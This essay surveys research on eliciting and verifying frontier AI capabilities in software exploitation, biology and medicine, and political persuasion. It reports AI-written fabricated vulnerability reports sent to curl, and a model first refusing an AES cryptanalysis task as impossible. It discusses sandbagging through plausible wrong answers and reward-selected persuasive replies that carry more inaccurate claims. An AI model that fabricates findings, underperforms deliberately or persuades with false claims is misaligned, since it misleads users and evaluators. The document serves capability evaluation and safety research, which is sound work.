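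In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du asked how much reasoning they could get out of base models without further training. Their method changes only how answers are sampled from the model. It raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, which makes likely answers much more common and unlikely ones much rarer.

That differs from the usual way of making a model more cautious, which sharpens its choice of each word separately. Suppose a model starts an answer with word A 60% of the time and then splits evenly among six continuations, so that each complete answer has a probability of 10%. The other 40% of the time it starts with word B, which leads to a single answer. Squaring the probabilities of the first word alone gives 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so A's share rises to 69%. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 for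 A and 0.16 for B, so B's share rises to 73%. B's answer was already the most probable complete answer, but ordinary sampling starts with A more often because A's 60% is the total for six less likely answers.

Nobody can list every possible answer to a real question, so the method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects each change according to how probable the result is under the model. This takes extra computing but no labelled data, judge or answer key. Karan and Du report that base models sampled this way nearly matched, and sometimes beat, the same models after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, science and code. One test ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where favouring probable answers may partly mean favouring remembered ones. Memorisation is less likely to explain the gains on code, which came from models that had been publicly available for about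 a year.

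## Software exploitation, where a working attack proves itself

An elicitor testing a model's hacking ability can usually run the attack to see if it works, instead of judging the model's work by reading it. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, designers hide a string of characters where the model shouldn't be able to read it, and the model has to retrieve it. For memory-safety bugs, a standard tool detects when the attack has triggered one. If the goal is to take over a machine, the elicitor can check whether the attacker gained administrator privileges.

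These checks almost never pass a failed attempt. If a flag consists of 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possibilities, so a billion guesses would almost certainly all be wrong. The false acceptance rate therefore stays far below even a very low success rate. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of the Firefox browser, which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found, were real.

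Running an attack can correct an expert's judgement. Claude Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, and wrote an attack that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Carlini and colleagues say that if they had only read the source code, they might have thought the flaw impossible to exploit, because a standard defence should have blocked the attack. That defence didn't apply there. They also describe two intricate attacks on Linux. They aren't specialists in that part of the system and don't fully trust themselves to explain the attacks, but they are very confident that the attacks work, because running them gives full control of the machine.

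The check has to match the claim, because a crash alone does not demonstrate a working exploit. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a trial on 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them but produced only eight distinct exploits. Carlini and colleagues separate these outcomes by grading each result on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. In about 7,000 runs, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and took complete control of ten targets.

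A working attack also doesn't prove that the model devised it. When Carlini and colleagues asked for exploits of known Linux flaws, the model sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. This is one reason they turned to flaws that nobody had reported.

### Who asked, and what it cost

The security researchers on the same project at Anthropic had plenty of training, unlike the engineers who woke up to a working exploit, but they used little of it in their prompt, a paragraph that essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability. The workflow was also simple. The model ranked a software project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, separate copies of the model searched the files in that order, and a final copy filtered out trivial finds.

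RAND, a research organisation, has tested people and an AI agent on the same hacking challenges. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), half of the 157 participants had access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Access mostly made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a Claude model run commands itself. The agent solved every challenge, even though the researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge.

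The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for a model to attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover of The Last Ones, a range whose 32 steps would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a better-defended network whose designers had not planted a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra 43.

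| Test | Elicitor | What confirmed success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight exploits at Anthropic | Engineers without formal security training | The exploit worked | One night |
| Search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system | Security researchers with a one-paragraph prompt | The system crashed | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs |
| RAND's challenges | Researchers using prompts without security knowledge | Captured flags | Under an hour each and under $20 in all |
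| The Last Ones | AISI | Full takeover of the network, in 3 of 10 attempts | Up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt |
| Zero Energy | AISI, which gave the models only the objective | An administrator's credential | Typically $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra |

The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would find it. The cost of the whole search is a fairer figure, though that search also produced several dozen other findings.

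Better elicitation may explain the RAND results, but so may a more capable model. The participants used chatbots, and half of those with AI access met refusals, while Claude Code could try things, see what failed and try again. Claude Code also ran on newer models, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. One agent captured a genuine flag by exploiting progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the result overstated what it could do unaided.

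AISI's staff are experts, but they used their expertise to build the target, working with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. To elicit the model's capability, the staff just stated a goal.

Criminals can elicit this capability just as easily. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an intruder who often gave AI agents only vague prompts and let them work out the details.

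### HAWK, and how much the researcher knew

Finding a flaw in a cipher's mathematics is usually work for specialists. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover the secret keys of HAWK. HAWK was a *digital signature scheme*, a method of proving that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. It was a candidate in a US government competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had already passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

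HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but not whether anyone could do so. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For HAWK-256, a small version, this reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security.

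One researcher worked with the model. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in model fees. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work.

The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in lattice cryptography. Most of the human advice concerned project management, such as how to keep track of ideas or which software libraries to use for checking results, so the model supplied the cryptography. But the researcher's background may still have helped in ways the instructions don't show, such as noticing when the work had stalled. Anthropic also provided the software that let the copies collaborate, consulted academics about the result and paid the bill. The HAWK case is good evidence that an elicitor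 can be far less skilled at a task than the model. It's weaker evidence about someone with no technical training, because nobody repeated the experiment with such a person in charge.

The attack was easy to check because it runs from start to finish. Anyone with the code can create a key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic published it on July 28, and PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had time to examine it before it was published. Few people were better placed to find a mistake in it or had more reason to look for one.

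A second attack cost about as much to discover but far more to check. Its target was a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. At first Mythos Preview didn't attempt the problem, on the grounds that progress was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, then sent a few more messages over the following days, insisting on the original target and a publishable result. None of these messages contained any cryptography. The model eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but an evaluator who had accepted its first answer would have recorded a failure.

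Nobody can run the AES attack, because the attacker would need encryptions of about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, so someone had to check the argument itself. The model found the attack in about a week. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then took nearly a month to become confident that it was right, though specialists would presumably have been faster. Eliciting either attack required no knowledge of cryptography, but checking the AES attack required a lot.

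### Real bugs that hardly matter

An elicitor who wants to know whether a model can find *important* flaws needs more than a crash. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program with billions of installations. During 2025 curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying for reported vulnerabilities in February 2026. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one report that described a successful check that never took place. The faulty function didn't exist, the crash didn't happen and the debugging output was made up. A maintainer could expose the report by trying to reproduce the crash, but this took time.

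According to *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), invented vulnerability reports have been practically absent since the spring. Reports now often include a working demonstration, which used to be difficult to produce and now takes "a prompt or two". But the models are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, and so are the people who submit the reports.

In May, Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, described a list of five security flaws that Mythos Preview had reported. After a few hours' work, his team accepted one, of low severity. In November, Anthropic's automated scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers' verdicts appear in Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

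| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report described the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it warned about. An evaluator would credit the scanner with 41 successes out of 45 if she counted real defects, and five if she counted vulnerabilities. Both counts are correct, but the second depends on how the maintainers define a vulnerability, and they had recently made their definition stricter.

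Other reviewers have been more favorable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 findings from an early version of the same scanner. They found that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Carlini and colleagues found that hired experts agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. However, the professional testers saw only findings rated high or critical, while the scanner had rated 44 of its 45 curl findings as low. Curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the world, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find. And its maintainer may be harder to persuade, because he has to fix and announce any vulnerability he confirms.

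Even when an attack works, the severity of the flaw is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's scanner also found a flaw in curl that lets a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, and the report included a complete demonstration. Stenberg praises the demonstration, but his team rated the flaw high rather than critical because several unlikely conditions would all have to hold outside the laboratory, and a real attempt would most likely cause a crash. The demonstration showed that the attack can work, but estimating how often it would work required knowledge of how people use curl.

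Some serious flaws never cause a crash. A login page can admit the wrong person while the program runs normally, and recognizing the error requires knowing who was supposed to get in. Carlini and colleagues say that with these *logic bugs* they lose their near-perfect means of checking the model's findings. All this makes assessment the slow part. Stenberg says it takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer.

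A reliable check on successes doesn't make failures any more informative. In August, Stenberg wrote that scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI could find nothing more in curl. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE then ran its own AI system and found six confirmed vulnerabilities within days. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but the later reports from Anthropic's scanner also suggest there was more to find.

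### Defenders, damage and attacks nobody scored

Capturing a flag at the end of a long attack doesn't show whether anyone would have noticed the attacker along the way. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and actions that would set off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre warning that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

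Evaluators could add defenders, but then the result would depend partly on how good those defenders were. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests will be much more complex and expensive, but are necessary now that models can solve the simpler ones. Damage is even harder to measure. An evaluator can confirm in seconds that a model has an administrator's credential, but she can't attack a working company to find out what a criminal could do with it. That depends on things like the victim's backups and how quickly staff react.

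Long attacks also limit how many attempts an evaluator can make. Three successes in ten attempts on The Last Ones give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts a month later, but the difference could easily be chance.

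The newer version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The original version had never solved it. Cooling Tower tests attacks on *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI pointed out that the original version had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computers, so its failure was little evidence about whether it could attack the equipment. When an attack takes many steps, an evaluator needs to know where the model stopped as well as whether it finished.

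Scoring only the final outcome gives credit for methods that the designers didn't foresee. In Zero Energy, a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The runs still counted as successes because the models recovered the credential, although the task was easier than AISI had intended. But this scoring misses any outcome that the designers didn't include. Zero Energy has no real users, for instance, so a model that was exceptionally good at tricking employees out of their passwords would have gained nothing from that skill. Similarly, AISI says that its estimates of how long a hacking task a model can complete apply only to tasks like those in its own "narrow cyber suite".

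## Biology and medicine, where lay users cannot check the advice

An elicitor usually finds out quickly whether an attack on a computer has gained control of the machine. Laboratory instructions are harder to check. Two sets can use the same vocabulary, follow the same order and sound equally confident, while one contains a mistake that will ruin the experiment a week later. A biologist might notice the mistake on reading, but a novice would have to do the experiment, which takes days and practical skill. If it failed, she wouldn't know whether the advice or her own technique was at fault.

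So good advice often fails in laboratory tests, although bad advice rarely passes them. For the most dangerous tasks, evaluators can't run these tests because doing so would be illegal, unsafe or both. Medicine has a similar problem, since nobody can ethically let a sick person follow untested advice to see what happens.

Researchers can still pose problems with known answers both to a model alone and to lay people using it. If the model does better alone, it has an ability that the people failed to bring out.

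### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written scenarios about a patient at home. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had settled the right answers in advance. Three groups, assigned at random, each used one AI model. A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group gave 600 responses.

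The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer.

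Some of the first loss came from what participants told the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what else the model could suggest.

The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

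The second loss occurs because participants often failed to recognize which suggestions were right. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, an improvement of less than five percentage points. One participant held back some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another trusted the suggestions because the AI "seemed pretty confident".

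People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the AI users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing what to do next. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, so there was less ability for users to elicit on this task than in naming conditions.

The comparison probably exaggerates the participants' failure somewhat. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favours whoever names more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. When tested alone, the model also worked from a scenario that doctors had written with the important symptoms included, a better description than most patients could give. The shortfall is best read as the difference between the model's performance on an expert's prompt and its performance in a lay person's conversation.

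### Biology on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall among 57 biology novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one programming task each, with or without AI. The problems came from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

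With AI access, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% after statistical adjustment, an increase of about three and a half times. The odds ratio was 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the paper mistakenly describes as 4.16 times more accurate. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without. Experts without AI scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. One task, in which participants received the key scientific paper at the start, showed no benefit from AI. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without.

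The models often did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, very hard expert questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

Luck explains little of the difference on the molecular biology test. Each question required selecting exactly the true statements from a list of at least four, so a blind guess would succeed at most one time in 16. The novices could consult several models and search the web, but they still scored about half as high as a model did from a single prompt.

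Humanity's Last Exam is the clear exception, but it is doubtful because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online. The researchers therefore stopped collecting data on it early.

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of the novices with AI tried to verify its answers. Yet novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that much of the checking hurt their performance. When assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Refusals don't seem to have been the main obstacle, since 89.6% showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

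Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading answers may be better safeguards against misuse than refusals. A determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere, while one who gets a plausible wrong answer can waste time pursuing it. A lay evaluator would be no more likely than that misled user to notice if a model were sandbagging with plausible mistakes.

The apparent size of the shortfall also depends on which models one compares. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares the assisted novices' 28% on the virology test with the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored alone. The novices used older models, so that gap reflects both weak elicitation and a year's progress in AI.

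### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no biology teaching.

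The five tasks modelled steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff measured the results without knowing which group a sample came from. The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%) did so.

This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

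The less demanding measures favoured AI. Cell growing succeeded for 68.8% of the group with AI and 55.3% of the group without it (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In a post hoc analysis pooling all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task of this sort an estimated 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

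The trial has no score for the model alone, because a chatbot can't do lab work. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), points out that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill in using it, so they may understate what the model can do. There were signs of poor elicitation. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph may help a model identify what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

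*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, gives a better idea of where things went wrong. It looked at a step that required choosing the right materials, which a person could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 members of the AI group had requested the correct materials, but only 12 went on to complete the task. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones and then used the wrong ones, so what had looked like a failure of laboratory skill was partly a failure to choose the right materials.

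| Members of the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Originally counted as requesting the right ones | 56 |
| Used the right ones in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Twenty-seven people used the wrong materials, and the original measure passed 23 of them, so its false acceptance rate as a check on people's choices was 85%. The corrected figures also make the laboratory work look easier. If only 29 people could have succeeded, the success rate in the hands-on part was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied. Nobody knows whether the people who chose the wrong materials would have done as well with the right ones.

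Even so, 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices failed. An evaluator who judged the models' advice by whether the experiment worked would have marked good advice as bad in most of these cases.

It's harder to say whether the wrong choices show a lack of ability in the models or a failure to elicit it. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step because they expected models to advise correctly when given enough context, and novices may often not have known what context to give. But they found that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

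### Grading the text instead

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. A company deciding whether to release a model usually has days or weeks, so most evaluators grade what the model writes instead of running a trial.

The simplest way to test a model is to ask it questions that experts have already answered. This makes grading quick, but the question writer has done much of the elicitor's work of deciding what to ask and how to word it. Hong and colleagues note that the standard biology tests use experts' questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is incomplete. In medicine, Bean and colleagues compared models' exam scores with the scores of people using the models to work through scenarios. They gave the models 236 exam questions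 about the conditions in those scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored under 20% on the matching scenario.

The researchers also tried replacing the people with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. The scenarios they found hard also differed from the ones people found hard, so in this trial their results did not predict what real users would get from the model.

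Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices used either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to write a plan for a dangerous biological task. Graders scored the plans against a *rubric*, here a list of 14 elements that a workable plan should have. Plans written with Beam scored lower, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

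A rubric can show that a plan covers the right topics without showing that the plan would work. Suppose a plan needs all 14 of its elements to be sound, and each has an independent 90% chance of being sound. The plan will score about 90% on average, but the chance that all 14 are sound is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. Reflection acknowledges that its trial also left out laboratory skill, troubleshooting and access to materials and equipment. Nobody tried out the plans. The threat was already known, so the trial didn't test whether the model could help with anything new.

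Other tests try to more closely reflect everyday lab work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Earlier tests used charts and images that scientists had selected for publication, which may be much clearer than everyday instrument output. The new tasks test whether a model can interpret an ambiguous result, but someone still has to produce that result.

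All the written tests leave out *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how normally learned by watching and doing, such as keeping samples sterile or telling by eye whether cells are healthy. How much this matters is disputed. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The laboratory trial gives them some support, since more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But the completion rate for the three central tasks was very low, which is evidence against their argument. The trial also spared participants some real difficulties, such as setting up a laboratory and obtaining materials.

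### Better models and better-informed users

Much of this evidence concerns old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tests a model released 21 months earlier. GPT-4o was about that old when Bean and colleagues published their results. A newer model might take over more of the elicitation by asking for information the user has left out. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models handle poor prompts much better, and they expect future trials to show more benefit for novices.

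However, models don't always ask questions without encouragement. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models with scripted patient messages about four cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the model's first reply recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. With an added instruction in the prompt, no first reply did this, and all of them asked at least three questions about how urgent the problem was. Twelve conversations per condition are too few to compare the models, but they suggest that one instruction can elicit better interviewing. Users don't have to write the instruction themselves, because developers can design assistants to ask for context. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes such assistants, including one that must spend at least four turns on questions before it answers.

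Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the doctors watching never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the AI got more information from patients than a form or a nurse would have.

An evaluator can also hire experts, who know what to ask and can often recognise a bad answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the paper's counts imply that the AI was right in 87.5% of the same cases, so the doctors would have scored about five percentage points higher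 by copying it every time.

The doctors were best at rejecting the AI's wrong answers when the sources didn't seem to support them. In those cases, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it 23 times out of 25. When a source did seem to support the AI's wrong answer, they kept the right answer only 8 times out of 23. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. Chanda and colleagues found that apparent support from a source was a good sign that an answer was right, so the doctors were following a sensible rule that usually works but can fail.

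Expertise doesn't reliably improve prompts either. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested AI agents on tasks involving specialist biology software, using prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail. The extra detail helped on some tasks but not on others, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. The agents often failed at work such as handling data, where more biological detail wouldn't help. Lee and colleagues conclude that even an expert may find it hard to predict what an agent needs to know. The leading commercial models also refused many of the requests, or external filters blocked them, so evaluators could learn little about the models' skill at those tasks.

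A malicious novice would have the same trouble as the lay evaluator telling good advice from bad, so a trial with novices may be a fair test of that threat. But unlike the evaluator, a malicious novice would be willing to break the law to try the advice out.

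## Persuasion, where the audience supplies the measurement

An argument is much easier to test than a laboratory protocol. An evaluator can ask people for their opinion of a policy, have them talk to the model, and ask again. Because she measures persuasiveness by how much their opinions change, she doesn't have to be persuasive herself, or even able to tell a persuasive message from a dull one.

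One person's change tells her very little, though. Someone who goes from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale may have found the argument convincing, misread the question the first time, or just thought about the subject for longer. So she averages over many people and compares them with a control group:

persuasive effect = average opinion after a persuasive conversation − average opinion in the control group

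An exploit can prove itself in one run, but persuasion takes an experiment. In effect, the evaluator pays for the judgement she lacks.

### A judge trained on changed minds

Burtell and Woodside pointed out in *Artificial Influence* (2023) that an AI system can write many candidate replies and use the most persuasive, like a politician with a team of speechwriters. But the system still needs a way to tell which reply is most persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues solved this problem with a four-step method that used data on real people's opinions. Their three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues.

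1. People rate their agreement with a political statement, discuss it with a model that argues for it, and rate it again.
2. A version of GPT-4o trains on 56,283 of these conversations, learning to predict from the conversation so far how far the person's opinion will move. It then serves as a reward model.
3. In new conversations, the subject model writes 12 or 20 candidate replies at every turn, and the reward model picks the one it expects to persuade most.
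4. New participants' opinions show whether the picking helped.

The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive. A typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies of two open Llama models | +2.3 |
| Reward model picks the replies of developers' finished models | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning the Llama models on about 9,000 successful conversations | +0.3 (not significant) |
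| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in pretraining | +1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the listener | +0.4 |

When the reward model chose its replies, the eight-billion-parameter Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Choosing among replies doesn't change the model that writes them, so Llama could already write the ones that were chosen.

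Fine-tuning on successful conversations may have failed because one person's change of mind is a noisy signal. Many of the "successful" conversations were probably ordinary ones with receptive listeners. A reward model that learns from both successes and failures can average out some of this noise.

The gain was much smaller for finished models such as GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that their replies are more alike, which leaves less to choose from. A rough formula shows why that matters. If candidate replies differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of s points, and the judge's scores correlate with true persuasiveness at r, picking the best of 12 gains about

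1.6 × r × s

With s = 2 and r = 0.5, the gain is 1.6 points. Halving either the variety or the judge's accuracy halves the gain, and the results don't show which happened. GPT-4.5 is probably a much larger model than GPT-4o, which judged it, so a weak judge is plausibly part of the explanation.

Expertise in persuasion was a poor guide to prompting. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried strategies from research on human campaigning, including *moral reframing*, which argues from the listener's own values, and *deep canvassing*, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. An expert might well have chosen one of them, and would have discovered the mistake only by measuring the results.

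### Persuasive and less accurate

The reward model learned to favour replies that changed opinions, whether or not their claims were true. Using it to select replies lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The prompt to use facts reduced accuracy more. Under that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

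In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, and they seem to have become less accurate as a by-product. When told to make things up, the larger Llama model made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

In the group's later experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People can be very bad judges of whether an argument is right even when they provide an excellent measurement of whether it persuades them.

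### Champions, canvassers and a charity

Those later experiments appear in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 competed against several groups of human persuaders, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | The models' lead, in points |
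|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Even so, no individual debater or lay persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models'. Someone trying to elicit the capability with human demonstrations would therefore have had nobody good enough to write them. She needed a prompt instead, and the models' prompt used the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. Anyone can now copy that prompt for free, but finding it took experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

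Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because transcripts marked with changes in opinion could help someone train a persuasive model.

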